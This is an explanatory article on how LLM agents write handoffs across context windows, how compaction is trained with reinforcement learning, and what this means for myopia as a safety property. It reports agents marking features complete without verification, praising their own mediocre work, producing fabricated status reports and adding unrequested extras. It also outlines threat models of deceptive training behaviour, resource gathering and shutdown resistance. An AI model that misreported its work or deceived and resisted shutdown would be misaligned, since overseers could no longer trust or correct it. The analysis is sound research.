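# Training AI agents to write handoffs for later context windows, and what it does to myopia

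## What are handoffs between context windows, and what is myopia?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A handoff is anything the agent leaves so that work can continue once the model can no longer see what it did earlier. It may be a summary, a file of notes, a task list or a codebase in good order. Developers ask for handoffs in their instructions and now also train models to write them.

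In AI safety research, myopia means caring only about a short, fixed period. Some researchers have proposed building myopic AI systems, on the theory that an agent that doesn't care about the future has little reason to scheme about it. Handoffs are relevant to myopia because an agent that writes one is working now for the sake of a later period.

### Running out of room

At each step, a language model reads a stretch of text and produces more. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Instructions, messages, opened files, command output, tool descriptions and the model's own reasoning all count toward it. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of Anthropic's current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and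 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

An agent can fill a context window with far more text than most people will ever type into a chat, because every file it opens and every test it runs adds text. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes tool results, reasoning and user messages accumulating until the agent either reaches the window's limit or runs up costs for text that no longer helps. Claude's interface rejects a request whose input is too long, and a response that reaches the limit stops there.

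Quality also drops before the window is full. As the number of tokens grows, the model recalls information from them less accurately, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs. Long texts are also less common than short ones in the training data, so models get less training on them. Anthropic therefore expects that developers who want the best performance will need to manage windows of every size carefully for the foreseeable future.

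Suppose a coding agent is adding a password-reset feature to a website. It has created the database table for reset codes and written the code that sends the email. After a long run of failed tests, it has also worked out that the codes expire too early because the server and the database are set to different time zones. Its context window is nearly full, but it still has to fix that problem and build the page where the user types a new password.

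One remedy is compaction. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and controls what it sees, has the model summarize the history, then replaces the history with the summary, and the same agent continues. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer versions of this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but leaves out redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. The agent no longer sees anything the summary omits. If the summary records only that the expiry tests are failing, the agent may have to find the time-zone mismatch again. Anthropic advises engineers to start with summaries that capture everything relevant and then trim them, since a detail may turn out to matter only later.

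The other remedy is a context reset, in which the harness clears the window completely and starts a new agent with a written handoff and access to the files. The new agent has never seen the failed tests. It might open a progress file recording that the table and the email work, that the expiry bug is a time-zone mismatch, and that the page does not exist yet. It must work out everything else from the code.

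Resets rely more on the handoff than compaction does, and they add delay and cost. An engineer at Anthropic says the company used them anyway because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The company nicknamed this "context anxiety", and found that resets stopped it but compaction alone did not. Opus 4.5, the next model in the engineer's project, largely didn't behave this way, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

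A session is one run of an agent that begins with no memory except what the harness supplies or what it can read from files. With compaction, a session can span several context windows. Agents can also take notes before the window fills. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept tallies over thousands of game steps, mapped the regions it had explored, and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After a reset, it read those notes and continued in-game training that had already lasted hours.

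### What training rewards

Developers train agents to do all this better mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's introductory course describes it in *Part 1* as learning by trial and error, in which rewarding an agent for a behavior makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The reward is a number. A rollout, also called an episode or a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject that, for a language model, each action is the next token, the episode runs from the prompt to the end of the model's answer, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. The reward may come from a second model that scores the answer or from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

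Some tasks give rewards along the way, and then training needs a rule for adding them up. The standard rule is the discounted return. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. The further off a reward lies, the more times γ multiplies it, and the less it counts.

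Suppose that writing a note lowers an agent's reward by 1 point now, because it could have used the tokens for something else. The note makes no difference at the next step and gains the agent 4 points at the step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 2.24. Skipping the note returns 0, so training favors writing it. At γ = 0.5, both choices return 0. At γ = 0, writing the note returns −1, so training discourages it.

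Murphy interprets the discount factor as a length of time. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T acts as if it has roughly T steps left, so a γ of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps. For language models, the horizon is usually limited by the end of the episode instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers normally set γ to 1, which means no discounting, because they are optimizing the answer as a whole. But if the rollout in the example stops one step early, before the reward from the note arrives, the return from writing the note is −1 even with γ = 1. The horizon therefore depends on where the episode ends for the purposes of training. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the span that counts the "incentivized episode".

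The last concept is the advantage, which is how much better an attempt or an action did than expected. A common recipe has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average of the others. If one attempt in four passes the tests and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1/3. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. Lambert notes that recipes like this give every token in an attempt the same advantage. A useless remark in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the decisive line of code, and it takes many attempts for training to favor the tokens that actually help.

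### Two senses of myopia

Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 "completely myopic" because it tries to maximize only its immediate reward. That description is adequate for textbook problems, but in AI safety it conflates two things that don't always occur together.

Myopic optimization is training that credits an action only for immediate or near-term reward. A myopic agent is one whose own aims concern only a short, fixed period, however developers trained it. "Aims" and "caring" here mean what the agent's choices reliably work to bring about, and imply nothing about feelings. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from the online AI safety community, makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and warns that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

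Evidence about what a training method credits is relevant to what the resulting agent aims at, but doesn't settle it, because training acts on behavior and different aims can produce the same behavior throughout training. For example, of two coding agents trained in one-hour rollouts, one might aim to finish its assigned feature and the other to keep the codebase healthy for years. Both may write the same tidy code and earn the same reward, in which case the reward doesn't favor either aim. Conversely, training over very long rollouts might leave an agent with a fixed habit of writing summaries in a format that happened to score well, and no aim regarding the work that follows.

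### Why short horizons looked safe

The safety case for myopia is that several kinds of bad behavior benefit an agent later. An agent that gathers more money, computing power or access than its present job needs can use the excess in the future. The kind of deception that worries safety researchers most is similar, because an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. Resisting shutdown gives an agent more time to act. An agent indifferent to everything after its own short period has no reason to do any of these things for the sake of a later benefit. It may still have a reason to avoid being interrupted partway through that period, but it has no reason to keep running after the period ends.

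*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates myopia with a button that gives the agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode presses it. An agent that gives the next episode a weight w presses only if 1 − 10w is above zero, so a weight of 0.1 is enough to remove the incentive. The essay argues for agents that press, even though holding back would be wiser for a person, because holding back has the same structure as deception during training. In both cases, the agent gives up reward now to get more later.

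The essay acknowledges limits to this argument. A short horizon does not make an agent's goal good. An agent could, in principle, pursue "do not press the button" as a short-term goal. Myopia also does not prevent mistakes. An agent built to imitate people might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that people want paperclips above all, and do enormous damage within its allotted period.

Stranger exceptions arise when the agent reasons about its own situation. If the −10 falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step, then refusing to press is in its immediate interest. An agent might also reason that its predecessors think exactly as it does, so that if it refrains, they probably refrained too and spared it the penalty. In both cases a short-sighted agent acts like a far-sighted one. The essay presents these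 cases as signs that nobody yet understands myopia well enough to rely on it. They do less to undermine the basic point that removing an agent's concern for later periods removes the most obvious motive for long plans.

### Where handoffs come in

The coding agent's note about time zones shows the difficulty. If a reset is coming, the note helps only a later session, because the session that writes it already has the information and is about to end. An agent that cared only about its own session would have no reason of its own to write the note, and might serve its goals better by using the last few thousand tokens on the unfinished page. Training that improves such notes by rewarding the finished feature therefore seems to reward attention to the future, which the safety case relies on agents lacking.

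How serious this is depends partly on when the period the agent cares about ends. If that period is a single context window, any useful summary serves a time beyond it. But if it covers the whole password-reset task, a summary written halfway through falls inside it, and the agent can write an excellent one while remaining indifferent to everything after the feature ships. That indifference would still rule out much of what safety researchers fear, provided the task is short and has a clear end. An agent that maintains the same codebase month after month may not have such a task.

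An agent may also write a good handoff without caring what happens to it, just as a nurse on the last shift before retirement still fills in the charts because that is part of the job. Similarly, a developer can make the note part of the agent's current task and reward it immediately, based on how useful it looks to a reviewer, without waiting to see what the next session does with it. MONA, a training method designed to be myopic, takes a similar approach. The agent would then have learned to write for a later reader, but that alone wouldn't show whether it had also learned to want anything from what the reader does next.

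## What do developers ask agents to leave for the next session?

The simplest way to get a handoff is to ask the agent for one. Developers who run agents over many sessions tell them what to save, where to put it and what to read when a new session starts. A well-documented example is the harness in Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*.

### One prompt for the first session, another for the rest

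Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop across many context windows, couldn't build a production-quality web app from a brief request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". They compare this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once. It would run out of context partway through a feature, and the next session would find half-written code with no notes. That session had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries weren't always clear enough to follow. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job finished. An independent summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that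 agents often marked features complete without checking that they worked end to end.

In Anthropic's solution, the first session, called the initializer, gets a special prompt and prepares the project for later sessions. It leaves a setup script, a progress file where agents log what they have done, a list of features, and a first commit in git, the standard tool for recording versions of code.

The feature list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 entries. Each entry described something a user should be able to do, gave the steps for checking it, and recorded whether the app passed. The steps for the "New Chat" button, for example, were to click it and check that a new conversation appeared in the sidebar. The initializer marked every feature as failing, so an agent that found a half-built app in a later session also found a list of everything still missing, which made it harder to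 conclude that the work was done.

Every later session gets the second prompt. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a conference talk about the harness, breaks the routine into steps:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress record.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, to confirm that the app works before changing anything.
3. Choose one feature that doesn't yet pass.
4. Build it, then try it out in the running app using a tool that controls a web browser.
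5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start another session with a fresh context.

Anthropic also has each session leave a structured update on its progress. Limiting a session to one feature makes it less likely to run out of context halfway through, and the browser test is meant to catch features that are in the code but don't work in the browser. According to the talk's notes, the team stored the feature list as JSON, a rigid data format. Its models could still overwrite a JSON file, but they were less likely to do so than with ordinary formatted text.

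In this routine, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, which is an obvious weakness. An engineer at Anthropic later wrote that agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. That engineer's harness, published in 2026, divides the job among three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, a generator builds it, and an evaluator clicks through the running app and grades the result. In the early version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each chunk of work on what would count as done. One agreement, for a video-game editor, listed 27 criteria.

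The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent produced a game in which nothing responded to the controls. The three-agent harness produced one the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The runs also differed in planning, testing and the amount of work attempted, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the written handoffs contributed.

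### Stopping early near the limit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem. It tended to wrap up as its context window filled, while it still had room to work. Anthropic preferred resets to compaction for this model because this tendency can persist after compaction, whereas a reset gives the work to a new agent with a clean window. The new agent receives a handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps.

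Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to illustrate how harnesses' built-in assumptions about what a model can't do unaided go out of date as models improve. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, but the behavior hasn't disappeared. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model occasionally suggests a new session during very long work, offers to summarize and hand off, or scales back its plans. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown, or else to tell the model in the prompt that it has plenty of context left and should continue.

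Early wrap-up looks like myopia at the level of the context window, as if the agent were treating the end of the window as the end of the job, but it could have more mundane causes. The model might have learned during training that an answer cut off in the middle gets no reward, so it is safer to deliver a modest result in time. It might also be imitating how long documents tend to end.

The remedy doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide for current models, suggests telling the agent that the harness will compact its context automatically and that it can keep working indefinitely. If that information alone changed the agent's behavior, it would suggest that the agent already cared about the whole task and had misjudged how much time it had. But the suggested prompt also includes an instruction never to stop early, and an agent that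 was only following that instruction would behave the same way.

### What the current guides ask for

The guide's main handoff instruction is to "save your current progress and state to memory before the context window refreshes." Anthropic had already recommended nearly identical wording in October 2025, in its guide for Sonnet 4.5 and other Claude 4 models. Much of the surrounding advice resembles the November harness. The agent gets a separate prompt for the first context window, where it sets up tests and scripts, and it works through a to-do list in later windows. It keeps test results in a structured file, writes progress notes in ordinary prose, and uses git to log its work and save checkpoints it can restore. One suggested prompt encourages the agent to use its whole context but not to run out with significant work uncommitted.

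The guide includes a short sample of such notes. It lists the session's fix to how the app validates login tokens, the failing test to investigate next, and a warning not to remove tests.

Anthropic also instructs the session that reads the handoff to review the progress notes, the test file and the git log, then run a basic test of the whole app before building anything new. The company says its latest models are so good at working out the state of a project from its files that developers should sometimes choose a fresh context window over compaction. For those models, a well-kept project directory supplies some of the information that a summary would otherwise have to include.

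For developers who do compact, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* supplies a much longer instruction. It asks for a summary that lets a new context window continue without redoing work. The summary must keep:

- problems that came up, and how the agent handled them;
- approaches it considered or abandoned, and why;
- decisions, preferences and constraints, stated exactly;
- where things stand now;
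- anything still open or promised;
- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names, numbers and exact wording.

Under the instruction, the agent should stay close to the user's own words but can condense its own reasoning to its conclusions. Preserving the user's wording seems a sensible use of tokens, because a constraint the user mentioned once, hours earlier, is easy to lose in a summary and impossible to recover from the code.

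A handoff can cover everything the next session needs and still contain false claims. For long runs, Anthropic recommends having Claude Fable 5 check each claim of progress against a tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

The same guide also recommends notes that stay useful after the task ends. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 performs particularly well when it can record lessons from earlier runs and consult them later. The guide suggests storing one lesson per file, with a one-line summary at the top, and recording both corrections and approaches that worked. The agent should update an existing note instead of writing a duplicate, and delete notes that turn out to be wrong. A progress note about the password-reset page stops being useful once the page works, but a lesson about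 how this user likes database changes done could help with every later project. An agent that cared only about its current task would have no reason of its own to record that lesson.

OpenAI leaves more of this to its software. Its current prompting guide, *Using GPT-6*, has advice on persistence, testing and delegation but no instruction to save state before a window fills. It lists compaction and preserved reasoning as API features. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 with compaction built in. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI introduced another method for Codex, its coding agent. Astra can keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes.

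An omission does less harm when the session history is searchable. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a talk by Anthropic's Lance Martin, explains that with simple compaction, the summary becomes the surviving account of what happened. If the system also stores a permanent log of the session, compaction changes only what the model currently sees, and the original events remain available. If an agent forgot to mention the time-zone mismatch, its successor could still find it in the log, but would need some reason to look.

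### Clean code as a handoff

A coding agent also leaves code, which whoever works on the project next has to deal with whether or not they read the notes. In its November harness, Anthropic asks each session to leave the project in a "clean state", which it defines as code fit to merge into a project's main version. The code should have no major bugs and be orderly and well documented, so that a developer could start a new feature without first cleaning up an unrelated mess. OpenAI sets Astra the goal of "clean, mergeable code" in its instructions for one coding benchmark, which resemble those it uses in Codex.

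Developers also put limits on this kind of preparation. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to overengineer by creating extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility nobody had requested. Its suggested correction includes the line "Don't design for hypothetical future requirements." Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or commits more tests than a change needs. When Anthropic instructed it to report such extras as follow-ups instead, it made substantially fewer unrequested additions, with no measurable change in how often it completed the task.

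The two requests are compatible. If the password-reset agent gives its functions clear names and keeps the expiry time in one place, any later session benefits. If it builds a general system for every kind of temporary code the website might issue, the next session has more to read, and the website may never need the system. Developers want agents to leave work in good order and to leave decisions about the project's future to the user. An agent with a strong concern for the codebase's long-term health might find it harder to leave those decisions to the user than an agent focused only on finishing the feature.

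### Measuring what later sessions inherit

Most coding benchmarks can't measure whether code is a good handoff, because they test it only once. Suppose an agent writes the same expiry time in three places, and all the current tests pass. A month later, another session has to change the expiry from one hour to two, but updates only two of the places. The original session's duplication caused the bug, but a one-time test would have given that session a full score.

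Several benchmarks from 2026 keep going after the first change. *SWE-CI* (2026) does it by generating each new requirement from whatever code the agent has produced so far. In its notation, with cᵢ for the codebase at round i and c* for the codebase it is compared with,

rᵢ = require(cᵢ, c*)

cᵢ₊₁ = code(rᵢ, cᵢ)

The first function uses a set of tests to find what the current code lacks and returns it as requirement rᵢ. The second is the agent's attempt to meet that requirement, which produces the next version of the code. The loop repeats, so a poor decision in one round is still in the code when the agent begins the next.

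*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code as the specification changes. The paper objects to benchmarks that split a finished program into a series of smaller problems, because the agent never has to choose a design and then build on it. It also notes that the share of tests an agent passes can hold steady while the code becomes harder to extend. A developer who watches only the test results might not notice this for some time.

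If an agent does badly on the fifth task in a sequence like this, the earlier code may be at fault, or the task may just be hard. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) addresses this with CodeThread, a framework that uses pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) to compare how well an agent builds a second change on agent-written code and on human-written code. The paper concludes that coding agents introduce maintenance problems that compound as others reuse or extend their code, and that current benchmarks and measures of code quality miss these problems. Some of them come from implementation choices that are confusing but cause no failure until a later task modifies the code.

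*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to longer histories. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, runs each later task twice, once from the code the project's developers left and once from the code an agent left. In a hypothetical case where later agents complete six of ten tasks from the developers' code and five of the same ten from the agent's, the estimated effect of inheriting the agent's work would be one fewer completed task. Task difficulty cancels out because both sets of runs use the same tasks. Other benchmarks that use a sequence of tasks can get the same estimate by adding runs from the developers' code.

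This is probably the best of the four designs for judging code as a handoff, because it measures what the next agent can do with the code. The design may still favor the developers somewhat, because people working on a real project often know roughly what is coming next and can prepare for it, while an agent sees only its current task.

An agent that cares about later sessions could still do poorly on these benchmarks, because it might lack the skill to foresee which design will cause trouble or might be obeying an instruction to keep its changes small. An agent that doesn't care about them could do well if it writes maintainable code only because most of the good code it learned from was maintainable.

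### What prompting alone shows

When a developer tells an agent to update a progress file before it finishes, the update becomes part of the current job. An agent that cared only about its own session could still write an excellent update, because its work would be incomplete without one. A prompted handoff is therefore evidence that the agent follows instructions and can work out what a reader will need, but not that it cares what the reader goes on to achieve.

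Agents' behavior before Anthropic added these instructions is only slightly more informative. They left half-built features and no notes, which an agent strongly committed to its successors would be unlikely to do. But they had run out of context in the middle of the work, and a conscientious person who lost track of time might do the same.

Agents sometimes write handoffs without detailed instructions. When Claude played Pokémon, Anthropic gave it no guidance on how to organize its memory, but it still developed maps and strategic notes. Those notes helped with the game it was playing, so an aim limited to that game would explain them. Fable 5's unrequested offers to summarize and hand off are stranger, because it makes them when it could continue, and the handoff replaces work it could have done itself. These offers are weak evidence of concern for the next session.

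As models improve, instructions may explain less of what agents do. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those instructions covered much more than handoffs. Still, if an agent keeps leaving good notes after the developer stops asking for them, the habit must come from its training.

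## How are agents trained to write better handoffs?

Developers train agents to write handoffs mainly by including compaction in training rollouts. An ordinary rollout ends when the context window is full, so the agent gets no practice at summarizing its work or continuing from a summary. If developers switch compaction on only after training, the agent may use it badly.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, on coding tasks without compaction. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 47.3% to 52.5% when it worked in a single window. With compaction switched on, its score fell from 50.5% to 48.2%, so training may have made it slightly worse at working across several windows. The same kind of training improved a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, when it worked with compaction. *ReSum* (2025) reports that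 ordinary training also improved search agents in a single growing context, but the improvement didn't carry over to contexts rebuilt from summaries.

### Compaction inside the training loop

The remedy is to have the agent compact its context during training just as it will in use. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how this works for Composer, the coding model made by the software company Cursor:

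1. The model works on a task until its context reaches a set number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request for a summary.
3. The model thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. The harness rebuilds the context from the summary.
5. The model continues from there, and steps 1 to 4 repeat as often as the task requires.
6. When the attempt ends, the training software scores the result and credits that one score to every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

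The rebuilt context usually contains a little more than the summary. Cursor's harness adds the agent's plan, its remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Li and colleagues keep the two most recent turns word for word, so the summary only has to cover the earlier turns.

Suppose the password-reset agent attempts its task twice. In the first attempt, it records the time-zone mismatch in its summary, fixes the mismatch within a few steps of the next window, and goes on to build the page. In the second, it writes only that the expiry tests are failing, spends the next window finding the mismatch again, and never finishes. The first attempt scores 1 and the second scores 0. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the first attempt more likely, including the sentence about time zones, and everything it wrote in the second less likely, including the vague summary.

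Rewarding an agent for its final score is a crude way to teach summarizing, because an excellent summary loses credit if the agent later breaks something unrelated. *RECAP* (2026) describes the final score as a noisy signal about any single compaction.

OpenAI was using some form of this training by November 2025. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI had observed the model working on a task for more than 24 hours, but it gave few details about the training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving a user's edits alone, but on compaction it only repeats the announcement. Neither document explains whether OpenAI credits summaries with the final score, as Cursor does.

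### What Composer learned to write

Cursor compared Composer's trained summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and the contexts it produced averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens.

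The shorter summaries also worked better. On hard tasks from Cursor's internal benchmark, they halved the error from compaction, whether the harness compacted at 80,000 or 40,000 tokens. This appears to mean that they halved the performance lost to compaction, not the overall failure rate. For example, if compacting with the long prompt lowered a model's score by six percentage points, compacting with trained summaries would lower it by three.

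In one task, Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. The task took 170 turns, and at one point the model condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. In it, the model noted that the standard C library wouldn't work because the simulator numbers its system calls differently from real Linux. It also warned against removing the finished program's symbol table, which the simulator needs to find the starting point, and listed what was still broken under a heading addressed to "the next assistant". Without the summary, the model could have reread the source code in a new window, but it would have had to rediscover most of these facts through failed attempts.

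Cursor rewards Composer for coding style and communication as well as the final score, and penalizes it for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Another penalty grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, but at a decreasing rate, so an extra step adds more to it on an easy task than on a long one. This penalty may be one reason Composer's summaries are short, although Cursor doesn't separate its effect from that of the final score.

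### Learning which details matter

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, give a mathematical account of the same idea. Their method, SUPO, treats a summary as one more action that the agent can do well or badly. In their notation, sₜ is the context before step t, aₜ is what the model writes, oₜ is the tool result that comes back, and L is the length at which the harness steps in. The next context is

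- (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), if that is shorter than L;
- (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, request for a summary), if it has reached L;
- (s₁, aₜ), if aₜ is a summary.

In the last case, everything disappears except the original task, s₁, and the summary.

A rollout with three summaries therefore breaks into four pieces. Each piece after the first starts with the task and the previous summary, and each piece except the last ends with a new summary. Lu and colleagues prove that the correct training update for the whole rollout is the sum of the updates for its pieces, with each piece weighted by the same final reward. Existing training software can then process each piece like an ordinary rollout.

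To calculate the advantage, SUPO compares eight attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same value. It compares whole attempts rather than individual pieces. A successful attempt with two summaries has three pieces, and counting its score three times would raise the average and make the success look less unusual. When Lu and colleagues calculated the advantage over pieces instead, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, was 49%, compared with 53% for the standard version.

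In one published example, the agent has a list of 13 students' heights and must count the pairs in which the later student is taller, calling a function to check one pair at a time. Before training, the agent wrote in its summary that the count so far was 28 and that it needed to check the remaining pairs, but it didn't identify them. In the next window, it couldn't tell where to resume without redoing the count. After training, it wrote that the count was 41 and to resume at pair (5, 7). It also claimed to have checked every pair "up to (4,6)", which is wrong, because it would reach a count of 41 after checking (5, 6). But the count and the starting point agree, and the agent needs only those two facts to continue in the next window.

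In a search task, the agent opened the same article before and after training. Only the trained agent's summary kept the names of the article's authors, one of whom was the answer.

SUPO's overall scores are harder to interpret, because it usually had more room to work than the method it was compared with:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | SUPO | Total room, ordinary | Total room, SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
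| CodeGym (function calling) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 39.0% | 53.0% | 64,000 tokens | 192,000 tokens |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 48.0% | 55.0% | 32,000 tokens | 320,000 tokens |

*Beyond the Context Window*, a later presentation of the work by Lu, Sun and colleagues, reports the coding result. Only CodeGym gives both methods the same total number of tokens to work with, and SUPO solves about four more problems out of 128 there. Still, it does so with a 4,000-token window, one-eighth the size of the other agent's. The larger gains elsewhere come from both better summaries and the chance to do more work. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the SUPO agent averaged 75 tool calls, compared with 28 for the agent confined to one window.

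The skill also carried over to longer chains of summaries than the agent was trained on. Lu and colleagues trained the search agent with at most two summaries per rollout, then allowed it up to 23, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 60%.

### When training discourages handoffs

Some rollouts hit the limit on steps or summaries before the agent answers. SUPO leaves these rollouts out of the training update rather than scoring them 0. When Lu and colleagues included them, the agents learned to avoid summarizing. More rollouts finished within a single window, the number of tool calls dropped quickly, and the success rate of rollouts that included a summary fell to zero.

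The cause is probably that long rollouts are the most likely to run out of time. Scoring them as failures makes the agent less likely to repeat anything in them, including good summaries, so it learns to finish early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly wrapped up its work as its context window filled. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's training had this flaw, but SUPO shows that penalizing unfinished attempts can produce such a habit even in an agent that has no view about the future.

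Cursor, by contrast, includes overlong rollouts because it saw no benefit from leaving them out in small-scale tests. It also says that self-summarization makes them uncommon. Penalizing overlong rollouts carries less risk when they are rare.

*AutoCompact* (2026) goes further and lets the agent choose when to compact. Its coding agent can call a compaction tool at any point. Whether the final code passes its tests determines the credit for that decision, for the summary, and for the work before and after it. An agent trained this way could learn to compact just after it finishes part of the job, when few details still matter, instead of waiting for the harness to interrupt it halfway through fixing a bug.

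### Crediting a summary written long before the end

SUPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, but CompactionRL tries to be more selective. It trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how a rollout will turn out from the context at each point. If the prediction improves after a token, that counts in the token's favor. In the usual notation, the change at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

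where V(xₜ) is the critic's prediction from the context xₜ, rₜ is any reward received at that point, and γ is the discount factor. The advantage of the token adds up this change and the ones that follow it:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much later changes count toward an earlier token. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ slightly below 1, so the final score counts gradually less toward tokens earlier in the rollout.

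Compaction interferes with this calculation. The training software processes a compacted rollout as separate segments, some containing work on the task and others containing a summary. Placing the final score at the end of every segment is the simplest way to share it, but this gives early segments too much credit, because each one is credited as if the task had finished when that segment did.

CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying each advantage in a segment by

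(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of trained tokens in all the later segments of the rollout. Trained tokens are the ones the model wrote, so a long printout from a tool doesn't add to N.

Suppose γλ is 0.9999 and the password-reset agent writes another 10,000 tokens after its summary. Without the correction, the final score counts at full weight toward the summary's last token. The correction reduces that weight to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as if the rollout had been one unbroken sequence.

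The match is exact only for the final score. In an unbroken sequence, a change in the critic's prediction right after a token would count almost fully toward that token, but the correction shrinks it along with everything else in the segment. Li and colleagues accept this because the exact calculation would prevent them from processing the segments in parallel. The approximate version still seems to help, since GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with it and 63.0% without it.

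Developers must also decide how much a summary should count compared with the much longer stretches of work around it. CompactionRL gives each token equal weight. If each segment had equal weight, a short summary would count as much as hours of coding, and a rollout with many compactions would count more than one with few. GLM-4.5-Air scored 6.4 points lower without equal token weights, losing nearly everything it had gained from training.

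*FoldAct* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that summaries get too little weight. If they make up 10% of the tokens, weighting all tokens equally gives them only 10% of the training signal, even though all the later work depends on them. FoldAct therefore calculates updates for summaries separately from updates for other actions. Li and colleagues didn't test that approach, so their result doesn't show whether summaries should get somewhat more weight than their length implies.

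### How much comes from training the summaries?

A better summarizer can help an agent solve more tasks. Before training anything, Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash do the coding while different models wrote its summaries. It solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 49.0% when one Qwen model wrote them and 55.5% when another Qwen model did.

But training with compaction could also help in a different way, by teaching the agent to work from whatever summary it gets. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained a version in which the agent still wrote summaries and continued from them, but the training update skipped the summary tokens. Researchers call this masking. All of the following scores are with compaction switched on:

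| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Trained with compaction, summaries masked | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Full CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 50.5% | 13.5% |
| Trained without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% |
| Trained with compaction, summaries masked | 54.5% | 12.4% |
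| Full CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% |

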